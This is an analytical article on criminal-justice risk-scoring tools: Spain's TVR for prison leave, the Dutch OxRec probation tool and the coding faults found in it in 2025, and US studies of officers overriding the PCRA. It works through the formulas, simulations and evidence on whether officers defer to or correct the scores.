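The Table of Risk Variables (TVR) was a response to the Alcàsser murders. The bodies of the three victims were found early in 1993, and one of the perpetrators had escaped the year before while on prison leave. The Ministry of Justice then commissioned the psychologist Miguel Clemente to develop a predictive tool, according to *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases*, an investigation by the Spanish journalism organisation Civio.

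His team studied nearly 1,500 prisoners. A third had never had leave, a third had returned from it and a third had absconded. Only 62 were women. Almost 1,200 were Spanish, and 83 came from outside the European Union and had no ties to Spain.

The prison administration introduced the TVR in 1995. Researchers knew its ten factors but not their weights until Fanega and colleagues found the weights in an undated report held by a few libraries. Staff enter the answers into a computer program that does not show how it reaches the result.

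| Factor | Worst answer | Points it adds to the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationality | No ties to Spain and no reliable sponsor | 4.63 |
| Escapes | Committed a new offence while at large | 3.46 |
| Drug dependency | Repeated failure to stop, or no attempt | 0.67 |
| Previous leave | None in the last two years | 0.40 |
| Pressure in prison | Threats, or a serious fight | 0.37 |
| Home life | Conflict, or no close family | 0.35 |
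| Distance | Leave more than 400 km from the prison | 0.33 |
| Closed regime | Held in it within five years, or several very serious punishments | 0.31 |
| Criminal career | At least two signs, such as four offences or a start before 18 | 0.25 |
| Previous convictions | Any | 0.24 |

Even the best answers carry points, which add up to 5.27. The formula subtracts 3.238 from a prisoner's total to get x, and then calculates a raw score between 0 and 1,000:

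raw score = 1,000 × e<sup>x</sup> / (1 + e<sup>x</sup>)

A conversion table turns the raw score into a percentage and a risk level. The levels are very low (5%), low (10–15%), normal (20–35%), high (40–55%), fairly high (60–75%), very high (80–95%) and maximum (100%).

Fanega and colleagues' weights can be used to calculate the risk in an individual case, although they do not work through one themselves. For example, a Spanish man applying for his first leave might have previous convictions, still use drugs occasionally, and have tried to stop without lasting success. The table adds these facts one at a time.

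| Answers | x | Raw score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer on every factor | 2.03 | 884 | 5%, very low |
| No leave in the last two years | 2.43 | 919 | 15%, low |
| Previous convictions as well | 2.66 | 935 | 30%, normal |
| Occasional drug use as well | 3.00 | 952 | 50%, high |

Under these weights, a prisoner who counts as settled in Spain and has no escape on record is rated high risk if he has any three of the other eight problems, with severe drug dependency counting as two. A count of two leaves him at normal risk or below.

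First-time applicants start with one of the three. Cruz Márquez and Moya Guillem (2017) explain in *Concesión de permisos de salida al agresor de género* that staff complete the TVR mainly for a first leave or after a significant incident. Most of the people they score have therefore probably had no recent leave. A man with a long criminal career will usually have previous convictions too, which brings his total to three.

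A foreigner's score depends almost entirely on one answer, about ties to Spain. Someone who has lived in Spain for five years with work and residence permits counts as Spanish. But an EU citizen with good ties to Spain scores 75% even with the best answer on everything else, and a foreigner with no ties and no sponsor scores 100%. A Spaniard who recently absconded from leave scores 60% if his other answers are the best possible. If he also committed an offence while at large, he scores 95%, still less than a foreigner with no ties or sponsor who has neither absconded nor offended on leave.

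Clemente told Civio that the prison administration considered nationality a key factor because of past cases and interviews. That may have been a reasonable suspicion, since someone with no home in Spain has less to return for. But the weight given to nationality is very large for one based on 83 people, and it leaves almost no room for anything else about a foreign prisoner to matter.

### Nearly every combination is high

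Fanega and colleagues calculated the risk level for all 6,144 possible combinations of answers. Only nine gave a low or very low level, and 30 gave a normal level. The other 6,105, which they report as 99.3%, gave a high level or above, including 4,792 that gave the maximum.

The 99.3% is the share of possible combinations rated high, not the share of prisoners. The calculation gives every combination equal weight, so three-quarters of its hypothetical prisoners are foreigners who don't count as settled, and three-quarters have an escape on record. Among the actual prisoners in the development sample, about four in five were Spanish. Fanega and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how often each combination occurs.

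A fairer test uses only the 384 combinations that describe a settled prisoner with no recorded escape. All 39 results below high are in this group, so about 90% of its combinations are still high or above. Many of those combinations will also be rare, so the actual share of applicants rated high could be well below 90%. Still, the rule of three suggests that a high result is ordinary for a first-time applicant with a record.

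Clemente, who blames the cut-off, told Civio that it should be at 50% and that the administration set it at 35% to avoid trouble, to the detriment of prisoners' rehabilitation. But even if the whole band from 40% to 55% counted as normal, 98% of the combinations would still be above it. The change could matter much more to real applicants, since many may be close to the line, like the man in the example.

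### How well it predicts

Civio reports that the TVR was right between 53.33% and 69.69% of the time, depending on the risk level. The article's Spanish version, García's *Las prisiones españolas usan un algoritmo sin actualizar desde 1993*, specifies that these figures come from the study that developed the TVR. Formulas are usually less accurate for new people than for the people whose data were used to build them, and Fanega and colleagues found no evidence that the administration had retested the TVR.

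The lower figure is barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The sample also had equal numbers of people who absconded and people who returned, but absconding is rare in practice. Cruz Márquez and Moya Guillem report 418 failures to return from 112,826 ordinary leaves in 2015, or 0.37%. Those leaves went to 25,361 people, so at most 1.6% of the people granted leave failed to return that year.

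Suppose the TVR correctly classified about 70% of the people who would abscond and 70% of those who would return. Among 1,000 people of whom 16 would abscond, it would flag 11 of the 16 and about 295 of the rest, so about 96% of the people it flagged would have returned. The true rate of absconding among all applicants may be higher, because boards refuse leave to those who worry them most. Chaves Pedrón (2025), in *Valoración penitenciaria del riesgo en los permisos de salida*, makes a similar point about the low national figure, though he doubts that granting leave more generously would raise it substantially.

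The percentages should not be read as chances of absconding. The lowest possible result is 5%, but the 2015 figures imply that the average person on leave had less than a third of that chance of absconding.

Women have a further reason to distrust the score. Margarita Aguilera, a lawyer who works with women prisoners, told Civio that women's reasons for breaching leave have nothing to do with men's. The sample used to develop the score included too few women to test her claim.

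### What treatment boards do with the score

A prisoner can apply for ordinary leave after serving a quarter of the sentence, if he is not in the closed regime and has no record of bad conduct. A technical team reports on him, and the prison's treatment board votes on the application. If the board agrees, a judge must also approve any leave of more than two days for prisoners in the ordinary regime. If the board refuses, the prisoner can complain to that judge and then appeal to the provincial court.

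The rules make it harder to depart from a high score than to follow it. According to Cruz Márquez and Moya Guillem, a team or board that goes against the forecast must give special reasons and set precautions for the leave. Staff also complete a second list, which has no formula and includes a TVR score of 65% or more, a conviction for violence against a partner, and an expulsion order. Any item on this list normally leads to an unfavourable report under a 2012 instruction. Under an earlier instruction, the results must not decide the matter automatically.

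Staff still describe having a good deal of freedom. María Yela, a prison psychologist since 1982, told Civio that boards refuse some people with good scores because they do not seem ready, and support others with bad scores because they need to get out. Ana Gordaliza, a social educator at Valdemoro prison, said staff often use the TVR to give "a slightly scientific whitewash" to a decision they have already made. She said that when the board thinks a foreign prisoner is ready, staff leave out the TVR and write in more detail about where he will stay and whether he uses drugs.

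Chaves Pedrón goes further. In his view, boards do not usually use the TVR to decide, and complete it only when a judge needs the file. He cites a 2018 case in Alicante, where a board refused leave to a man with a normal score of 30% because he had not paid enough compensation. The court granted the leave, noting that his prison wages were too low to seize. If Chaves Pedrón is right about the timing, the score could not have influenced those boards, so any agreement between their decisions and the score would not be evidence that they relied on it. But he gives no count of how often this happens.

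Nobody has published figures on how often boards grant leave despite a high score. Civio asked the Interior Ministry for the number of grants at each TVR percentage in 2023 and 2024, and the ministry replied that it could not analyse the TVR statistically. It later supplied the number of leaves granted to Spaniards and to foreigners, but did not separate foreigners with ties to Spain from those without.

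The nearest substitute is a study by Cruz Márquez and Moya Guillem of 86 men convicted of violence against a partner. Half had been on ordinary leave, even though the 2012 instruction made their offence a reason for an unfavourable report, but some may have had leave before that rule applied. Cruz Márquez and Moya Guillem found no link between leave and nationality or previous convictions, and they doubt that the tables have much influence on decisions about these men. However, they did not have the men's TVR scores and used similar information from files and interviews instead. The sample included only nine foreigners, so the study could easily have missed an effect of nationality.

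The prison administration describes the TVR's role much as its staff do. It told Civio that the TVR is "just another tool" and that decisions depend mainly on the technical team's overall study of the prisoner. It had no reform under way but did not rule one out.

### A reason to refuse that is nearly always available

Provincial courts give the score particular weight. Civio found 250 of their decisions from 2024 that referred to the TVR, and 206 of these relied on the result. In 169, the court refused leave because the level was between high and maximum. In the other 37, the court used the score to go against the treatment board, either granting leave the board had opposed or refusing leave it had supported. Even when the score was normal, some courts refused leave that a board had supported, calling that level of risk unacceptable.

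These figures are good evidence that the TVR score can outweigh the opinion of staff who know the prisoner, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's description of it. But they come only from published appeals that mention the TVR, so they do not show that courts rely on it in 82% of leave cases. The search would miss any decision that granted leave without mentioning the score.

Citing the score can also count the same fact twice. Daniel Amelang, a lawyer, told Civio that courts cite a prisoner's foreign nationality and then his high TVR result, even though the nationality produced the result. A court in Burgos rejected this kind of reasoning in 2009, holding that a high score was not a proper ground for refusal because it came from facts, such as drug dependency and previous offences, that the sentence had already taken into account. Prisoners would find it hard to make this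 argument themselves. A former Valdemoro prisoner said his refusals listed several reasons, such as his long sentence, along with "TVR" and an unexplained number. Amelang said lawyers do not see the board's report until they appeal to the provincial court.

A high score beside a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the score caused the refusal. For example, a board might never look at the TVR and grant leave to 40 of 100 applicants, 90 of whom have high scores. If its decisions are unrelated to the scores, about 54 of its 60 refusals and 36 of its 40 grants will go to people with high scores. The board can cite the TVR in each of those refusals but must give special reasons for each of those grants, so a board worried about blame would find the refusals much easier to defend.

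## The Netherlands: probation advice with a miscalculating OxRec tool

Dutch probation officers must complete OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, whenever they advise on a suspect or a convicted person. Their software copies the result into the report, so they can't leave it out, whereas some Spanish prison staff say they leave out the TVR score. OxRec's result had been wrong since the probation service introduced the tool in 2018, and nobody noticed until inspectors examined the code in 2025. Officers had always been free to depart from the result, so the fault was in effect an unplanned test of whether people using their own judgement catch a tool's mistakes.

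Most of the evidence comes from *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report that the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published on 12 February 2026, based on an investigation it carried out between January and October 2025.

### How the score reaches the report

Three organisations share Dutch probation work: Reclassering Nederland, a branch of the Salvation Army, and a service for people with addictions. They advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service on how likely someone is to reoffend and which conditions might reduce that risk, such as treatment or a ban on entering a certain area. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note for the state secretary, civil servants acknowledged that this advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

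The officer starts with files and interviews, then uses structured professional judgement to work through the RISC, a questionnaire on nine areas of the person's life: offending, housing, daily activities, money, family, friends, drink and drugs, mental functioning, and attitude.

OxRec, which comes last, consists of 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as age, time in prison, previous violence, education, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. It uses the answers to calculate the chance of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, within one year and within two. According to the Algorithm Register, the two-year percentages determine the risk levels.

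| Risk level | Any reoffending within two years | Violent reoffending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 30% | under 10% |
| Medium | 30–49% | 10–29% |
| High | 50% or more | 30% or more |

As soon as the result appears, the software prompts the officer to enter her own final judgement. She can choose a different level but must give reasons. The percentages and levels go into the report automatically, so the prosecutor, the judge and the person concerned can see the score even if she rejected it. The inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, but the real number is probably higher because Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

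In principle, officers form an opinion before opening OxRec and use the score to check that opinion. But they enter their final judgement only after seeing the score, and by then they may no longer be sure what they thought before.

### What the agreement figures measure

Officers completed OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgement matched its result in 78% of cases. The inspectorate requested these figures for its investigation, and they presumably come from the probation service's case system. Officers always saw the score before entering their final judgement, so, as the inspectorate acknowledges, nobody can tell from the 78% whether they would have judged differently without the score.

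If every mismatch was a departure, officers departed from OxRec about 9,600 times a year. That is far more often than in Catalonia, where the head of the rehabilitation service said validators changed the RisCanvi result in 5% of cases. The software may explain part of the difference, since Dutch officers have to enter their own risk level even when they agree with the tool, and Catalan validators do not.

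The inspectorate does not report how many departures went up and how many went down, so readers cannot tell from the Dutch figures whether officers there share the English reluctance to go below a high score. It also does not specify whether the 78% refers to the level for any reoffending, for violence, or both. It leaves out the distribution of levels, which is needed to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

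Agreement was higher, at 82.1%, for three tools that officers use with men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The STATIC-99R scores ten mostly fixed facts, such as age and previous convictions. The STABLE-2007 covers 13 factors that can change, such as impulsiveness and hostility towards women, and the ACUTE-2007 covers seven that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. Officers used the STATIC-99R about 1,500 times a year, the STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times and the ACUTE-2007 about 400 times.

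The higher figure is not good evidence of greater deference. To score the STABLE-2007, the officer must judge how hostile, lonely or impulsive a man is, so when her final level matches the result, she is partly agreeing with her own judgment. She has also had about six months of special training and can see how many points each answer added, which OxRec doesn't show. The software also doesn't combine the results of the three tools, although the manuals call for a combined level, so a match may depend on how someone combined them by hand.

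The risk labels also mean different things in different tools. The STATIC-99R classes a man as "high" risk if his chance of reoffending is at least 19.6%, whereas OxRec classes a 25% chance of any reoffending as "low". Officers see no percentages for the sexual offending tools, and the inspectorate warns that officers could easily misread the levels.

### "Flipping a coin"

The probation service's written training material describes OxRec as a supplement to the officer's judgement and tells officers that they may depart from the tool's result. But a training podcast from the service's academy told officers not to disregard OxRec, because their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

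The inspectorate cites no evidence for that comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the podcast's advice to use both. If an officer's judgement were a coin toss, combining it with the score could only make the prediction worse. English staff did better than chance when they judged the risk of serious harm without a score for serious violence, with an AUC of 0.60. OxRec's AUC was only 0.68 when its developers tested it on Dutch data. The two figures concern different outcomes and can't be compared closely, but they suggest that both staff judgement and OxRec are imperfect, and that OxRec is probably somewhat better.

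Elsewhere in the podcast, a speaker discusses what to do when OxRec rates the risk as low but the officer thinks it is medium. The officer could check whether the percentage is only a point or two short of medium and adjust her professional judgement accordingly. The inspectorate treats this as encouragement to adopt the score. It could also be sensible advice, since a 29% estimate and a judgement of "medium" hardly conflict. But it has officers use the percentage to decide whether they really disagree with the tool, and OxRec was miscalculating that percentage during these years.

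The inspectorate sees a risk of automation bias in this training and of anchoring in the order of the screens. Both inferences are reasonable given how the service set up the system, but the inspectorate did not test whether either bias occurred.

The inspectorate also interviewed five officers who use the tools. They said that OxRec weighs as heavily in the final judgement as their own estimate, that it saves them some thinking and justification, and that it could decide doubtful cases. Some also said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews can't show how common these habits are. Still, it is awkward to admit to an inspector that a tool saves thinking, and the admission suggests that some officers used the score to avoid work as well as to check it.

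### What drives the final judgement

Van den Berg, Bruggeman and colleagues (2021) at VU University Amsterdam looked for the same influence in case data. Their *Validatiestudie risico- en beschermende factoren van de RISC* analysed how much OxRec and the nine areas of the RISC contributed to officers' final judgement. According to the inspectorate's summary, the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence on the judgement about reoffending in general. For violent reoffending, the OxRec score had the most influence. The researchers nevertheless concluded that OxRec was not decisive.

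These findings are compatible because the other factors combined can outweigh the single most important one. The final judgement differed from the OxRec score in 22% of cases, so the score did not decide every case.

However, an analysis of completed cases can't separate the influence of the score from the influence of the facts behind it. OxRec asks about previous violence, work, income and drug misuse, which officers have already considered in the RISC. A man with a long record of violence will tend to get a high score, and even an officer who ignores that score will tend to give him a high final level.

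The faults in the software could help to separate the two, because they moved the score without changing anything about the person.

### Three faults in the code

The inspectors compared the service's program with the formulas that OxRec's developers had published. They found three faults, all present since 2018.

In the most serious error, the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for prisoners on everyone else and vice versa. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for other people. As an invented example, suppose two men give the same answers except that one has served a year in prison, and the correct estimates are 53% for him and 46% for the other man. If the swap reverses these figures, the former prisoner drops from high to medium risk and the other man rises from medium to high.

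The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as though they had never been there. This mistake cancelled out the swap, so the software used the right formula for them.

The third fault was that the program used the wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula for any reoffending, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. OxRec is a Cox regression model, in which a risk factor multiplies the rate of reoffending by e to the power of its weight. The mistake therefore cut the estimated rate for people who misuse drugs by about 6% (e<sup>−0.059</sup> ≈ 0.94). An estimate that should have been 50% would come out at about 48%, enough to move the person from high to medium risk.

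Other problems came from choices the service and the developers made. The developers built OxRec from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. When they tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68 and its estimates were much too high, so they scaled all the estimates down by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights. The Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 questions. For example, someone who looks after children or does voluntary work counts as employed in the Netherlands, but only paid work counted in the Swedish data.

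The Dutch version also omits two of the original questions. The service removed the question about migration background because it would have discriminated directly. The program instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. The other omitted question asked about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data did not cover this, so the program assumes that nobody has such an illness. An officer could easily believe that a remaining, more general question about mental health problems also accounts for psychosis.

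### 21%, 6% or a quarter

To estimate how much these errors mattered, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each, it calculated both the risk level the developers intended and the one the Dutch software produced.

| Level from the Dutch software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
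| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For any reoffending, about 21% of combinations were therefore given the wrong risk level, and in about two-thirds of those the correct level was higher. The estimated percentage was always at least slightly wrong. Underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and overestimates 6.2, and a few errors exceeded 15 points. Estimates for violence were less affected because the two swapped formulas differ less for violence.

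The inspectorate's press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), instead puts incorrect estimates at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The inspectorate doesn't explain the difference, but the figure could come from combining its results for any reoffending (21% wrong) and violence (6% wrong). The share of combinations with at least one wrong level would be between 21%, if all those with a wrong level for violence also had one for any reoffending, and 27%, if none had both. The press office may also have rounded 21% up. When a member of parliament asked about the quarter, the state secretary answered with the 21% and the 6%, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026).

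The simulation counted combinations of answers, not real cases, as did the Spanish researchers' calculation for the TVR. Describing its result as a share "of the recommendations" is therefore a bigger problem than the rounding. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 gives about 9,100 wrong levels a year, but the true number could be much higher or lower.

The comparison also combines the effects of the software faults and the omitted questions. Its "intended" version includes migration background, which the service could not lawfully have used in this way. It also exaggerates how often the software underestimated risk, because it gives combinations with severe mental illness as much weight as those without, although few people on probation are likely to have a psychosis. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026),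 the government's response, attributes the whole 21% to faults in the software, which the simulation does not support.

The main direction of the errors is uncertain. The swap raised the estimates for people who had not been in prison, and the service uses OxRec for many such people, including suspects. If they make up most of the caseload, risk levels may have been too high more often than too low.

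### Did officers correct the errors?

Nobody has checked whether officers departed from OxRec more often when it was wrong. The inspectorate did not examine how the scores affected the advice, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. The question can't be settled from the 78% agreement rate either. If OxRec showed the wrong level in 210 of 1,000 cases (the simulation's share, used here only as an illustration), officers could reach 78% agreement by departing mostly from wrong levels or mostly from correct ones.

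| | Agreed when the level was right (790 cases) | Agreed when the level was wrong (210 cases) | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers reject every wrong level | 780 | 0 | 78% |
| Officers can't tell right from wrong | 616 | 164 | 78% |

The first row is almost certainly too good to be true. Officers saw a percentage and a risk level but not the weights, so they could not tell which answers had produced a high score. A five-point error is also smaller than the uncertainty in anyone's own forecast, so an officer who thought a man had roughly a 40% chance of reoffending had no reason to object to 35%.

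The call workers in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow wrong scores, had an easier task. The fault in their tool affected only some calculations, and they could check a strange score against the caller's account and the records. The Dutch errors were systematic, and officers had never seen correct OxRec results to compare them with. In the Catalan experiment, people's first estimates drifted towards the algorithm's as they saw more of its results. If Dutch officers learned in the same way, eight years of low scores for prisoners could have lowered their own estimates of prisoners' risk. Their judgement would then have included part of the tool's error, even when it was sincere and seemed independent.

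Officers also had little chance to notice the errors, because they often never find out whether someone they advised on reoffended. The service values OxRec partly as a substitute for that feedback, but the tool miscalculated for years.

Some errors should have been easier to catch. An officer who knew that a man had a psychosis, and that OxRec ignored it, could have raised his risk level. The inspectorate found that officers did not learn enough about the tool to recognise when it was less reliable, and that the service had too few software tests to detect the faults. Since the formulas were public, calculating a few prisoners' scores by hand would have exposed the swap in an afternoon. That check was the job of whoever installed the program, and it seems unfair to expect officers to have caught the swap through case-by-case judgement.

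### Records that could settle it

The government maintains that it cannot determine afterwards whether the faults changed officers' advice, because advice always rests on human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. This is right for a single case, since an officer can't reliably say what she would have written three years ago if the screen had shown 52% instead of 47%.

It is too pessimistic for thousands of cases taken together. The service must have both the displayed levels and the final judgements, because calculating the 78% required both. The inspectorate also notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, so the service probably still has the answers to OxRec's questions. Researchers could recalculate each score with the three faults corrected and the two omitted questions still left out. They could then compare how often officers departed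 from levels that were right, too low and too high.

If officers were correcting the tool's errors, they would have raised scores that were too low and lowered scores that were too high more often than they changed correct ones. The comparison should be between cases with similar displayed percentages, because a small error changes the risk level only when the estimate is near a cut-off, and officers probably disagree more often there even when the score is correct.

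The cut-offs allow another test of whether OxRec's labels influence officers. People with displayed estimates of 29% and 30% are nearly identical, but OxRec labels the first group low risk and the second medium risk. If officers' final risk levels jump between these two groups, the label must be influencing the officers.

Fixing the swap also changed scores suddenly. The ministry says the probation service corrected it in autumn 2025. From then on, people who had not been in prison should have received lower estimates than similar people assessed a month earlier. If officers' final risk levels fell at the same time, that would be good evidence that they relied on the score. The ministry refers to "some" adjustments but names only the swap. If the service left the six-month rule in place, the two mistakes no longer cancelled out for people with short prison terms, who began to get the wrong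 formula when everyone else began to get the right one.

None of these tests would show whether the officers' judgements were accurate. Even when calculated correctly, OxRec often scores a person who doesn't reoffend as higher risk than one who does, so an officer who departed from the score may have been right because of factors the formula doesn't include.

### A mirror that was hard to remove

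In its defence, the probation service says that officers, not OxRec, make the assessment. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary relays its description of the tools as a "mirror" that supports professional judgement but does not replace it. The service adds in the Algorithm Register that officers consult colleagues and explain their choices, and that research it commissioned found the tools work as intended. It also argues that a formula combined with an officer's judgement predicts better than the officer's experience alone and guards against gut feeling.

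The departures partly support this defence, since staff who merely copied the score would not disagree with it in 22% of cases. But they don't show that officers departed from the score whenever they should have. The service told the inspectorate that stopping OxRec would have very damaging operational consequences. The state secretary later explained to parliament that the change seemed small but affected so many staff that the service needed time to agree new ways of working. Some of this is the ordinary difficulty of changing procedures in three organisations, but it also suggests that officers depended on the score more than the word "mirror" implies.

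In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service dismissed the warning, replying that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the estimate by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, leaving it out would reduce accuracy only slightly. The inspectorate considers the current use of neighbourhood and income unlawful because the service never justified it. Officers' judgement offers little protection here, because they can't see how much of a man's risk estimate comes from his address.

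The inspectorate told the boards of the three organisations about its first findings in July 2025. The organisations paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the earlier rate of use, officers would have completed it about 25,000 more times in those seven months, including some after the swap was repaired. The score had helped officers defend their advice, but one reason the ministry gives for the pause is that they should not have to answer for using the tool.

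The state secretary answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. The government also says it cannot trace the effect on advice or sentences, so this answer means only that it knows of no such case.

During the pause, the sexual offending tools remain in use, and officers continue to estimate the risk of reoffending with the RISC. A second officer or a group of colleagues may check the result, but a colleague who reads the first officer's conclusion before giving an opinion can be anchored by it, just as an officer can be anchored by an OxRec score. Judging separately would avoid this. If the service calculated corrected OxRec scores without showing them to officers, it would learn how often the scores agree with officers' independent estimates, which the 78% figure could not show.

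The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all the software, testing the tool again on Dutch data and investigating possible discrimination. The Algorithm Register listed OxRec as "in use" in December 2025, and one of its entries changed to "in development" in February 2026. The state secretary expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026, but neither the February letter nor the answers of 4 March gave a date for the tool's return.

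## Whether overrides improve prediction: follow-up studies

A formula can use only the facts built into it. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which could not account for it because too few people in the data had a broken leg.

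Probation officers meet people whose risk scores leave out important facts, and overrides exist so that staff can act on those facts. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives the example of a woman who has a high actuarial score but is physically incapacitated. *Betting Against the Odds* describes the override as a product of the long dispute over whether formulas or people predict better.

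The broken leg is a strong reason for an override because it determines the outcome, the observer can be sure of it, and the formula leaves it out. A relapse into drinking is a much weaker reason because it raises the risk by an uncertain amount, and most risk tools already include questions about drinking.

Meehl later argued, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians see too many exceptions. Even a careful officer will find it hard to use rare exceptions well. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a circumstance that justifies overriding the score. An officer spots nine of them but also wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. She overrides about 59 risk levels, only nine of them with good reason. If a mistaken override does as much harm as a justified one does good, she improves on the tool only when she wrongly sees an exception in fewer than 1% of ordinary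 cases.

Follow-up studies test whether real officers do better than this by comparing the tool's risk level and the officer's changed level with what people went on to do. The large studies are all from the United States and Canada.

### How raising levels can weaken a ranking

Suppose a tool rates 800 people low risk and 200 high risk. The reoffending rate is 10% in the low-risk group and 40% in the high-risk group. Staff then raise 200 of the low-risk people to high risk, choosing them no better than chance.

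| | People | Reoffenders | Reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, before overrides | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| High, before overrides | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Low, after overrides | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| High, after overrides | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The reoffending rate of the high group falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. A manager who saw only that figure might think supervision had improved. The AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.63 because 180 people who will not reoffend now have the same risk level as the most dangerous group.

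Staff could choose whom to move from low to high risk better than chance and still make the ranking worse. If they chose at random, the 200 people they raise would include 20 reoffenders, a rate of 10%. To keep the AUC at 0.68, the 200 would have to include 32, a rate of 16%. If the rate were 14%, staff would have correctly picked out people who were riskier than the average low-risk person, but the ranking would still be worse because those people would be placed in a group that reoffends at 40%, and 14% is much closer to the low-risk group's 10%.

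### The US federal studies

Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people on federal supervision who were first assessed with the PCRA, the federal risk tool, between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, raising it in about 99% of those cases. Just under half of the overrides applied the policy on sexual offences, and nearly all the rest were discretionary. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, excluding arrests for breaking the conditions of supervision.

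The people with overrides had a lower rearrest rate (15.0%) than the whole group (18.9%), so overrides were not concentrated on the people most likely to be rearrested. This doesn't show that officers chose badly, because nearly half of the people with overrides had originally been rated low risk. The study then compared how well the original and changed risk levels ranked the people with overrides.

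| Reason for the override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of changed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy, such as severe mental illness | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These figures are weak evidence against the overrides, because officers put 93% of the people in the first row at high risk. With so many ties, the AUC must be close to 0.5 however well officers chose whom to override. Suppose officers raised some low-risk and some moderate-risk people to high, and 35% of those from low and 45% of those from moderate reoffended, compared with 40% of the people already at high. The overrides would be well judged, but the AUC among the people raised would still drop to 0.5.

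A better test is whether the people officers moved to a higher risk level went on to offend more than people who started at the same level and stayed there. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), an earlier and smaller study, makes this comparison. It followed 58,524 people for a year after an assessment in 2012 or 2013. Officers had overridden 9.4% of the risk levels, and 98% of those overrides were upward. The table compares people who kept their original level with people whose level was raised to high.

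| Original level | Contacts a month, kept / raised to high | Arrested within a year, kept / raised to high | Arrested for violence, kept / raised to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 / 3.1 | 4.0% / 4.2% | 0.6% / 0.6% |
| Low/moderate | 1.7 / 3.3 | 10.9% / 10.8% | 2.2% / 2.7% |
| Moderate | 2.5 / 3.7 | 21.0% / 21.0% | 5.3% / 5.3% |
| High | 3.3 | 32.0% | 8.7% |

At each original level, the people whom officers raised to high had almost exactly the arrest rate that level implied. The 1,272 people whom officers moved from low to high had an arrest rate of 4.2%, compared with 32% for people originally rated high. This is strong evidence that the overrides did not pick out people who were more likely to be arrested.

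Most of those 1,272 were there because of the policy on sexual offences, so the comparison is weak evidence about officers' own judgement. The people whom officers moved up by one level provide better evidence. Officers raised 928 people from low to low/moderate, about 670 for discretionary reasons, and 3.6% had a new arrest, compared with 4.0% of those left at low. They raised 787 people from low/moderate to moderate, about half for discretionary reasons, and 12.6% had a new arrest, compared with 10.9% of those left at low/moderate. This second difference is in the direction officers would have expected, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

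Overrides doubled the high-risk group from 5.7% to 11.4% of the caseload and lowered its arrest rate from 32% to about 22%. The AUC for all 58,524 people fell from about 0.70 to about 0.67. This drop was much smaller than the one in the larger study, from 0.67 to 0.56, because more than 90% of people kept their original risk level.

### Reasons the tool had already counted

Officers' written reasons for discretionary overrides help explain why the overrides added so little to prediction. In the larger federal study, officers cited drug or alcohol problems in 25% of the discretionary overrides they explained, mental health in 14%, and failure to comply and a history of violence in 12% each. Over half of the reasons concerned facts that the PCRA already measures, such as substance abuse, criminal history and employment. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers thought the tool gave these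 facts too little weight. An officer may be right about that in a particular case, but a drug problem already entered in the tool is not a fact that the tool leaves out.

Some overrides reflected workload rather than a prediction. Officers raised the risk level because the person had to wear an electronic tag or pay off a fine, both of which mean more work for the officer. If a service wants to record workload, it should do so separately, because anyone reading the file later will take "high" to mean dangerous.

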